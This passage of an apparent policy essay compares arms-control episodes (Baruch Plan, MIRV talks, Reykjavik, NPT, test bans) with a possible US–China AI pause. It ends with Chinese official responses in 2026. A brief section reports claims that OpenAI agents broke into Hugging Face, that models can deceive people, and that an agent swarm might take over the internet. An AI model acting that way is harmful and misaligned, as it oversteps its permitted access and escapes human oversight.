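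Documents from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, support some of Smith's suspicion. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

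A trailing state that expects to catch up can therefore be the loudest advocate of a ban. It gives up little by proposing a ban without inspection, and the proposal embarrasses the leader. Gromyko's proposal shows why a government's public support for a halt should not be treated as evidence that it would accept a verified one. The better test is whether it would let inspectors in before the leader had given up its advantage.

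### A test that only one side had run

By 1970 the United States had tested missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had not yet tested any. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), each government proposed a ban that would have stopped the other's programme at a less convenient stage than its own.

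The American proposal covered testing and deployment. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American government talking points, calls these the easiest activities to verify, since outsiders can track a missile in flight. But a test ban would have left only the Americans with a proven design. The Soviet proposal covered production and deployment but not testing, so Soviet engineers could have perfected their own. It also excluded the on-site inspections needed to check factories.

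These positions make the Soviet Union look like a trailing state that refused to let a treaty keep it in second place. But it had another reason to refuse. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, Moscow preferred an agreement that covered only missile defences because it could then keep modernising its missiles.

But the United States may never have made an offer that it wanted Moscow to accept. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had already rejected a complete ban on testing and deploying MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a historical paper on the decision, describes a struggle between the State Department, which supported a ban, and the White House and the Pentagon, which opposed it. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that a test ban was the key to verification. Senior Soviet officials had told him they believed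 their government would have accepted a test ban, even though only the Americans had tested a MIRV.

Kissinger disagreed, and recollections of what Soviet officials believed are not strong evidence of what the Politburo would have done. But the delegate's account is plausible, because the Soviet Union could have accepted being one test programme behind if the alternative was thousands more American warheads. The delegation asked for authority to explore the idea. By the delegate's account, Kissinger did not grant it because he was not sure enough that Moscow would refuse.

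The agreements of 1972 limited neither MIRVs nor the total number of warheads. They allowed the Soviet Union up to 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, a difference that the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office attributes to America's technical advantage. That advantage did not last, as the Soviet Union developed its own MIRVs sooner than Nixon and Kissinger had expected. Some Soviet missiles could also lift much heavier loads, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs.

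Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 seeking Soviet concessions on MIRVs. By then the United States had less to offer, because the Soviet Union was close to having MIRVs of its own. A leading state that turns down a limit while it is well ahead may later seek one on worse terms.

### Reykjavik and the laboratory

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine work on SDI to the laboratory for at least ten years.

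Reagan offered to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing" it permitted, as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) records. The two governments disagreed about how much testing the treaty permitted. According to the writer Christopher Klein, Reagan wrote in his diary that Gorbachev's wording "would have killed SDI".

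Gorbachev's demand seems puzzling because Moscow had ridiculed SDI as ineffective and easy to get round, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority* pointed out that month. One explanation is that the proposed cuts would have made even an imperfect shield valuable. If a shield stopped 90% of incoming warheads, an attack with 5,000 would still land 500, but an attack with 50 would land only five. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviets also worried that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there.

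The demand also set a limit that outsiders could check, since satellites and radar could detect a large test in space, though not an experiment indoors. Gorbachev was willing to tolerate research he could not monitor as long as the United States did not take the visible steps needed to turn it into a weapon.

Gorbachev soon retreated, and by 30 October 1986 he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on SDI research, according to Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive. It was too late for the larger deal, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his aides, and the American military opposed giving up ballistic missiles. But in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with on-site inspections and no new limit on SDI.

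The United States had not abandoned the shield and still held its lead. Soviet leaders most likely dropped their demand for a halt because they came to see the shield as less dangerous, or at least as less urgent than reducing existing missiles. If cheap countermeasures could defeat it, they could tolerate finishing second. A trailing state can likewise stop demanding a halt if it no longer believes that the leader's project will work.

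### How the cases compare, and where AI differs

| Proposed limit | Trailing state's outlook | Effect on the leader's advantage | Ease of checking | Trailing state's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms freeze, 1898–99 | Russia feared falling behind | Would have stopped new weapons but kept existing forces | Delegates dismissed inspection | Proposed it |
| Naval holiday, 1912–13 | Germany could catch up only if Britain tired | Would have preserved it | Fairly easy | Refused |
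| Washington ratio, 1922 | Japan feared being outbuilt | Preserved it, with compensation | Fairly easy | Accepted, then left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union was building a bomb | Would have preserved it at first | Inspectors before disarmament | Rejected |
| Gromyko's plan, 1946 | Soviet Union was building a bomb | Would have removed it quickly | Checks left until later | Proposed it |
| MIRV test ban, 1970 | Soviet Union expected to develop MIRVs | Would have preserved it | Fairly easy | Refused, perhaps not firmly |
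| Laboratory limit on SDI, 1986 | Soviet Union feared a new American lead | Would have blocked it in advance | Easy in space, hard indoors | Demanded it, then gave way |

Trailing powers were keenest to stop weapons that their rivals did not yet have or that they themselves could not easily afford. They resisted limits that let the leader keep what it had already built or tested. Japan was the main exception, and it received compensation. How easily a limit could be verified did not predict whether trailing states wanted it. Germany refused a limit that would have been easy to verify, and the Soviet Union proposed one that nobody could verify.

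An AI pause has features of both kinds of limit. Like Gorbachev's demand, it would block a decisive advantage before anyone had one, but like the MIRV test ban, it would let the United States keep everything it had already developed. A Chinese leader's view of a pause may depend on whether they are more concerned about American superintelligence or about today's models and chips.

The calculation for battleships also applies fairly well to chips. At Huawei's present output, China's share of computing capacity would shrink, so a freeze would help the country unless imports, smuggling or faster growth at Huawei made up the difference.

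Cost is one of the main differences between these weapons and AI. Artillery and warships strained government budgets, so Russia and Japan could save money by accepting limits. AI companies expect to make money from better models, and governments expect those models to raise growth. A pause would therefore cost both the leading and the trailing country income, even if people could keep using existing models.

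The prize in AI may also be much larger. Germany's navy was useful even though it was smaller than Britain's, and the Soviet Union could still deter an attack when it had fewer warheads than the United States. Second place in a race to superintelligence might be worth nothing. Compared with the governments in these cases, the trailing state would then have more reason to want a halt and the leader more reason to refuse one. The fear of losing control of the technology also has no close counterpart here, since the ruin Bloch predicted required a war and an AI catastrophe might not.

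AI also differs from SDI because the trailing side copies the leader. Chinese developers rely on American methods for much of their progress, so a halt would remove a threat to China but also cut off a source of improvement. Gorbachev had no comparable reason to want the Americans to continue with SDI.

Finally, governments had more time to notice a violation than they would under an AI pause. A new battleship took years to complete, and a missile programme needed repeated flights that other countries could track. A training run can finish in weeks inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. This makes AI development more like the laboratory research that Gorbachev was prepared to allow.

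## How states without the bomb judged test bans and nonproliferation

Most countries have never come close to owning a nuclear weapon. A ban might restrain powerful states or deny these countries a weapon they could one day want. Their choices tended to depend on how soon they could have built a bomb and whether a hostile neighbour already had one.

### Nehru's standstill

On 2 April 1954, a month after an American test in the Pacific contaminated Japanese fishermen, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on hydrogen bomb tests. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had such bombs, and Nehru wanted both to stop testing them at once, even if limits on production and stockpiles had to wait. He also asked them to publish what they knew about the bomb's effects, according to the UN's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954).

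India had no bomb and could not expect to build one soon, so it would have given up nothing by accepting a standstill on testing. A standstill would also have reduced a danger India already shared, and Nehru complained that Asians always seemed nearest to the explosions. A middle power that fears superintelligence but cannot build it is in much the same position today.

India also had very little influence. The Soviet Union proposed adding India, China and Czechoslovakia to the five-country disarmament subcommittee, but lost the vote ten to one. The commission attached Nehru's proposal to its report and took it no further.

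In February 1955 Britain had atomic bombs and had decided to build a hydrogen bomb, but had not yet tested one. That month Prime Minister Winston Churchill refused to support a suspension of nuclear tests. The Labour MP John Strachey argued that a suspension would be "self-policing", because scientists could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world (Hansard 1955). But easy verification did not address Britain's need to test its hydrogen bomb.

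Nehru was much warier of international control than of a halt. In a speech to parliament in May 1954, he objected to an American proposal for an agency that would own uranium mines and atomic plants in every country and post its own guards there. He thought the great powers would inevitably run the agency, and that they could restrict atomic energy with little harm to themselves because, unlike India, they had plenty of other power. In *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, Nehru (1954) said India would limit its own freedom of action if other countries did the same, provided that a few of them did not dominate the arrangement.

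### France and China stay out

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The two superpowers had each carried out hundreds of tests by then and could keep refining their weapons below ground. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

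President Charles de Gaulle said France would not sign the test ban. If it gave up its young nuclear force, he said, "her own security and her own independence would never more belong to her" (quoted in Time's *Cold War*). He mocked the many governments, including India's, that had signed without being able to test: "It's a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel" (quoted in Time's *France*).

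The United States tried to make signing the test ban more attractive to France. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, John F. Kennedy asked de Gaulle to keep France's position open while they explored a new understanding. Kennedy also hinted in public that the United States might share technology that would make further French tests unnecessary. Compensation had helped persuade Japan to accept a smaller navy in 1922, but it could not persuade France, which wanted the bomb mainly to avoid depending on the United States.

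China judged the treaty more harshly, and on 31 July its government called it "a big fraud". Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), a hostile account from Taipei, reports Beijing's charge that the three nuclear powers wanted to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and bind the hands of everyone they threatened. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposes instead that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons, beginning by closing foreign bases, creating new nuclear-free zones and ending all tests, including underground ones.

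Peking Radio accused Washington and Moscow of working together to stop China from getting the bomb. The State Department denied it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The Chinese had reason to be suspicious, since American officials had considered crippling their nuclear programme and the Soviet Union had stopped helping with it in 1959.

Indian diplomats did not believe that China wanted a total ban. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha 1964), a confidential paper for India's foreign ministry, called China's proposal for one a tactical move to defeat the treaty and justify a Chinese bomb. In 1958, when China's nuclear programme was rudimentary, its foreign minister Chen Yi had supported suspending tests. In October 1963 he told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power".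 India's foreign ministry was not neutral, since India had lost a border war to China a year before Sinha wrote, but Chen's two statements support the ministry's view of the proposal.

In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator that China would need "a long, long time" to build a nuclear force of any importance. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) promised never to use the bomb first and again proposed a conference on a total ban on nuclear weapons. It noted that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing the 1963 test ban treaty. It also explained the bomb as a matter of status: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty."

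China said it would not have needed a bomb if every country had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. Nobody tested that offer, so it is unknown whether China would have kept to it. But like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, a total ban would have required the leading states to give up the most. The treaty that China rejected would have stopped it about 15 months before its first test, while letting the leading states keep everything they had built.

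### What the Nonproliferation Treaty offered

The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a device 26 months before the cutoff. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify that it is keeping this promise.

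Members without the bomb receive two things from the holders in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits countries to help others develop it if they can. Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and requires them only to negotiate.

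Governments have often described the promise as stronger than that. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said the countries with nuclear weapons had committed themselves to "eventually give them up". The Endowment argued that other countries' support for nonproliferation depended on progress in cutting existing arsenals. The treaty gives those countries little power to insist on cuts. Article VIII lets any nuclear-weapon state block an amendment, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, so they could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

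The assurance most states gained that their neighbours would not build the bomb may have been worth more than either promise. Suppose a country values having its own bomb at 3 and loses 2 for each neighbour that has one. It has two neighbours, and both will build bombs if it does. The country gets 3 − 4, or −1, if it builds and 0 if all three sign, so it should sign even if the superpowers never disarm. But if one neighbour already has the bomb and will keep it, the country should refuse, because it gets −2 by signing and still gets −1 by building.

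Most countries were in the first position or had an ally to protect them. India, next to a nuclear-armed China, was closer to the second.

Almost every state eventually joined the NPT. NTI's *NPT Tutorial* counts 185 members without the bomb. BASIC's *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018) notes that only North Korea has left, and that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. These numbers partly reflect pressure. Stimson Center's *India and NPT after 50 years* describes "persuading and/or coercing" governments to join as a Herculean effort for American officials, so a signature does not always show that a state thought the bargain was good.

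Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the negotiators of the Nonproliferation Treaty had two conflicting worries: the spread of the bomb to more countries and the arms race between the superpowers. The treaty has done far more to limit the spread than to slow the race. That suited countries that mainly feared their neighbours, but disappointed those that had hoped to restrain Washington and Moscow.

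### India's public and private reasons

India had asked for a treaty that bound countries both with and without nuclear weapons. In 1965 it and seven other non-aligned countries persuaded the UN General Assembly to call for an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations". The resulting Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, and it required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory and was among 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the draft in June 1968 by 95 votes to four.

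India's public argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left out much of the story. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of government papers by an Indian research institute, finds that India had decided to refuse the treaty before the superpowers presented their joint draft. The diplomat M. A. Husain then advised ministers on how to explain the decision. The first public objection he listed was that the treaty did nothing about the growth of existing arsenals. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) admitted that this position was "purely tactical" and not very convincing, because most countries understood the treaty as a way to stop the spread of weapons.

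Husain also advised against making too much of the Chinese threat. If India seemed to be refusing because of China, the superpowers might remove that excuse by offering India more protection. Talk of the threat could also strengthen Indians who wanted a bomb.

P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, was equally frank in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968). He wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests, and that it should vote for any improvements but say they did not go far enough. He added in brackets that it was "safe to predict that they will not".

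India's objections to the treaty may have been tactical, but they were also correct. The treaty required inspections only of states without the bomb, and India would have had to give up the bomb permanently while China kept it. Haksar objected to these inequalities in a top-secret note to the prime minister, where he had no foreign audience to persuade. But the papers suggest that better terms on disarmament would not have changed India's mind.

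Husain's note also reports that the superpowers had privately told India they needed to preserve their lead over China while China threatened India and others. A freeze on American and Soviet weapons would have helped China catch up. A middle power that fears a near rival more than it fears the leader may therefore prefer that the leader keep advancing. Some Asian governments could see an AI pause the same way, especially one that allowed China to draw level.

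### A test ban that arrived too late

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The explosion was underground, so it did not break the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1968 Husain had called the distinction between peaceful and military explosions "scientifically untenable".

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions, began in Geneva in 1994. India had asked for a halt to testing forty years earlier and at first took an active part. In June 1996 its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that the draft was "not the CTBT that India envisaged in 1954". The nuclear powers had already gathered data from their tests and could go on improving weapons with laboratory work and computer simulations. Ghose wanted the treaty to be a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons by an agreed date. She also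 said India had to consider its own security, because countries around it were continuing their weapons programmes.

India was also angry about the Nonproliferation Treaty. In 1995 its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, complained that India and others had expected the nuclear-armed states to stop improving and enlarging their arsenals, and that this balance "was never honoured" (quoted in Ghose, *Negotiating the CTBT*).

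Another dispute concerned Article XIV, which prevents the test ban from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it. According to the Indian government, negotiators introduced this wording on 28 June, after India had announced that it would not sign. The rule was meant to ensure that nobody was left out, but it gave India a veto it had not asked for and made its refusal to sign look like an attack on everyone else's treaty.

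India blocked the treaty text in Geneva in August. The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India insincere and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL, 1996). Supporters then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to three. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, pointed out that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had shared India's objections (United Nations, *Press Conference Sponsored by India*, 1996). Nearly all of them voted for the treaty anyway. They had no nuclear tests to give up, so they could think the treaty unfair and still prefer it to no treaty.

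Ledogar's suspicion soon looked justified. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India then stopped testing. By December it was offering to make its voluntary moratorium legally binding, according to IDSA's *CTBT at 20*, which presents this as proof that India had objected to unequal treatment and not to a test ban as such. But a state that had finally run the tests it wanted would also be expected to make such an offer.

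France and China had changed position in the same way. France pledged that its tests in the South Pacific would be its last and then supported a complete ban (The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*). China announced a moratorium in July 1996, after 45 tests, and signed the treaty immediately after the United States (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs). *After the CTB... India's intentions* calls it ironic that India, the first country to propose a test ban, became its bitterest opponent, but the table suggests a simpler explanation.

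| State | Stage of its own programme | Response to a test ban |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1954 | No weapons programme | Proposed one |
| Britain, 1955 | Planning its first hydrogen bomb | Declined |
| China, 1958 | Rudimentary | Supported a suspension |
| China, 1963 | About 15 months from its first test | Refused |
| France, 1963 | Three years after its first test | Refused |
| India, 1996 | One test in 1974, more in prospect | Refused |
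| France and China, 1996 | Testing finished | Accepted |
| India, late 1998 | Testing finished for the time being | Offered to make its moratorium binding |

Each state supported a ban when it was far from the capability or already had it, and opposed one when it was getting close. Eight cases involving four countries are too few to prove a rule, and the treaties differed. But if AI follows this pattern, a near rival would be hardest to persuade when it thought it was about to catch up, which is also when the leader would most want an agreement.

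### A ban without the weapon holders

In 2017, nearly fifty years after Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty committed its members to pursue disarmament negotiations, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

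All nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined. Japan and the NATO members without nuclear weapons, which all rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either. Most of the countries that did join had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Nonproliferation Treaty, so the new ban required little more of them. It did not remove any other country's warheads.

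Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hoped to make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties had done for landmines and cluster bombs. Some banks and pension funds now avoid companies that make nuclear weapons because of the treaty. It also commits members to help victims of nuclear testing and allows nuclear-armed states to join and disarm on a fixed schedule.

Some supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) argue for it on security as well as moral grounds. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped to bring about the treaty, titled his essay in the European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2024* (2024) "Time to engage seriously with the TPNW's security concerns". A large nuclear war could cause famine in countries that had no part in it, so those countries have a direct interest in how nuclear-armed states behave.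 Countries that aren't building superintelligence have the same interest in how its makers behave if those makers might lose control of it.

An AI ban modelled on the 2017 nuclear ban treaty would bind the states that could not have built superintelligence anyway. It might discourage companies and researchers from working on it, and it would give the leader an agreement to join if it changed its mind after an accident. But in the meantime it would do nothing to stop the leader from winning. The proposed middle-power coalitions would add sanctions, which the 2017 treaty lacks, because their planners do not expect disapproval to be enough.

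### Halting before or after the capability exists

The nuclear treaties all came after at least one state had the bomb. A halt at that stage divides the world into states that have the weapon and states that don't, however fair its wording. If governments stopped AI development before anyone had a decisive strategic advantage, the halt would deny that advantage to everyone.

In the inequality that compares a pause with a race, a pause was worth 0.5 to each state because it preserved a balance in which nobody dominated. If the leader already dominated, a pause would preserve that dominance, and would be worth only as much to other states as living under the winner. A near rival that considered life under the winner worthless would keep racing if it had any chance of catching up. A middle power with no chance of catching up would still prefer a pause if it could tolerate the winner, because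 a pause would remove the risk of catastrophe. This resembles the nuclear record, in which near rivals resisted the bans and most other countries signed them.

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and France, China and India all eventually joined it. The precedent is encouraging, but this ban was fairly easy to accept because missiles on the ground could already reach any target, so nobody had to give up much.

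An AI pause would not be a clear case of stopping in time, because the United States already has stronger models and about seven times China's computing capacity, and it would keep both. That lead makes a pause less attractive to China, but it falls short of domination, so a pause could still be worth accepting. In the running example, racing is worth 0.16 to a near rival that would lose everything by coming second. That rival should accept a pause if it values the present, unequal balance at more than 0.16.

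That could change as models improve. If a pause let the leader keep using systems far better than anyone else's at breaking into enemy networks or designing weapons, trailing states could fairly complain that the treaty protected a monopoly. They would also have trouble judging whether it did, because outsiders cannot see a model that a company keeps for internal use, whereas nuclear explosions showed the world who had the bomb. The United States would probably have to let other countries examine its unreleased systems to persuade them that a pause had come in time.

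If an AI treaty let each country keep whatever it had trained by a certain date, as the Nonproliferation Treaty did with bombs, near rivals would have good reason to rush before it was signed. A common ceiling on capability would avoid this, because a country that was late could still train up to the limit afterwards.

Inspection raises a similar problem. A treaty that opened Chinese data centres to inspectors but not American ones would repeat the arrangement India objected to in 1968. The main proposals for a pause avoid this imbalance between the two superpowers. But a governing council initially controlled by those two countries, as in MIRI's draft, would give middle powers the same worry Nehru had in 1954.

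Middle powers would also want something like Article IV of the Nonproliferation Treaty, with guaranteed access to AI for medicine, education and industry. This may be harder to provide than civilian nuclear power, because a reactor can supply electricity without giving its owner a bomb, while a more capable general-purpose model may bring both the benefits and the dangers.

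## How China has answered proposals to slow down

China is the one trailing state with a real chance of overtaking the United States, so its answers are the best available test of Alexander's claim that the losing side has more reason to stop. Between July and December 2026, Chinese officials warned several times that people could lose control of AI. They never offered to slow down, but they did not refuse when a reporter asked directly whether they would.

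### Xi's speech in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Xi 2026) matters more than anything a spokesperson has said since. Xi wanted governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control", using laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

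Xi gave more of the speech to growth and access. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of the world economy. He wanted AI to gallop like a fine horse, "with both speed and stability", which suggests he sees no need to choose between safety and speed.

Xi aimed part of the speech at Washington, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes such overstretching as a longstanding Chinese complaint. American-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced technology. Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes. China is offering other trailing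 states a share in AI, and a halt would make that offer less attractive.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Beijing's best-known reply was to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

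Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

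Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was proposing a slowdown, not a pause. He expected the United States to keep its lead. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He still supported export controls on advanced chips.

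These are poor terms for a state that fears losing. Suppose the slowdown cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The table shows what the slowdown would be worth to a near rival, using the same illustrative values as before.

| Near rival's prospects | Value if defeat is worth 0 | Value if defeat is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed, 20% chance of winning | 0.16 | 0.544 |
| Slowdown, 20% chance of winning | 0.18 | 0.612 |
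| Slowdown, 10% chance of winning | 0.09 | 0.576 |
| Mutual pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If defeat is worth nothing, the slowdown improves the near rival's prospects by only 0.02, while the leader's rise from 0.64 to 0.72. The near rival would do better to race if the slowdown cut its chance of winning below about 18%. A mutual pause would be worth three times as much to it as racing. Fear of an American victory could therefore lead China to reject Amodei's slowdown and still want a pause.

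If China could accept losing the race, it should prefer the slowdown to either alternative, even if slowing down made a Chinese victory less likely. An unenthusiastic response to Amodei would then suggest that Beijing thought the danger was small or did not believe that American companies would slow down.

### What Beijing rejected in September

On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank Center for American Progress. The next day, China's foreign ministry said that both countries were major AI powers and should cooperate more, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

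Amodei's essay appeared that weekend, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development. On Monday 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and called for "open and inclusive" development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

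Guo did not say whether China would slow down, although his remarks were hostile and news reports treated them as a rejection of Amodei's plan. He was objecting to the description of China as a threat. The ministry's own post on X, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026), presents his words as a response to claims that a "Chinese AI advantage would pose U.S. national security risks".

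When reporters asked Guo on Tuesday about the dangers of AI itself, he was much more conciliatory. He said governments should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role.

*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study did not cover political leaders. Chinese leaders do not seem to have been put off for long, since they agreed to formal talks with Washington later that month.

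### A dialogue with two names

After President Trump visited Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They gave it a formal structure when Xi visited the White House in late September. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the first talks were due in November. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), the two sides would discuss AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

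Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to set up an emergency line, form a working group on pacing, and agree on which dangers would justify it. The channel for incidents resembles the emergency line, but the announced aims include neither slowing development nor the harder request, talks on pacing.

Guo called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. He referred to them as "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", avoiding the American name. Two days earlier the ministry had said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This polite response did not commit China to the idea that superintelligence was coming.

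### The same answer in December

In December Amodei went further than he had in September, saying he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" if it included China, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last long, but he wanted governments to try.

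On 8 December 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the country would agree to "a coordinated decision to slow the pace of AI development". Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had noted Amodei's remarks. She said it was important to calibrate regulation and strengthen safeguards against loss of control, and that China supported "in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation" on AI safety at the UN and elsewhere (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, official transcript, 2026).

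Mao repeated part of Guo's 15 September statement almost word for word, and both drew closely on the end of Xi's July speech. The ministry had settled on this wording before Amodei proposed anything, so Mao's answer is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to a serious offer.

China has not publicly received an offer to pause from the United States. Dario Amodei had spoken of a pause, but he runs a company, Anthropic, and cannot commit the United States to anything. Trump had said in September that he wanted to keep racing. Even the question put to China in December was about a slower pace, not a pause.

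Asked at the same briefing about the treaty banning nuclear weapons, Mao said China shared its ultimate goal, but that disarmament must proceed step by step and take account of "the reality of international security". China has called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964 and still has them. China can support a goal for decades without accepting a limit, so the ministry's warnings about AI do not show that China would sign a treaty to halt development.

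### Who speaks for China

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. In January 2025, for example, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said humanity must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

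These officials were asking for rules. Ding wanted the UN to lead discussions on them, and Zhang was talking about people's ability to stop a dangerous AI system, not about an agreement to stop building better systems. The memo quotes Xi on loss of control but leaves out his enthusiasm for AI as a source of growth.

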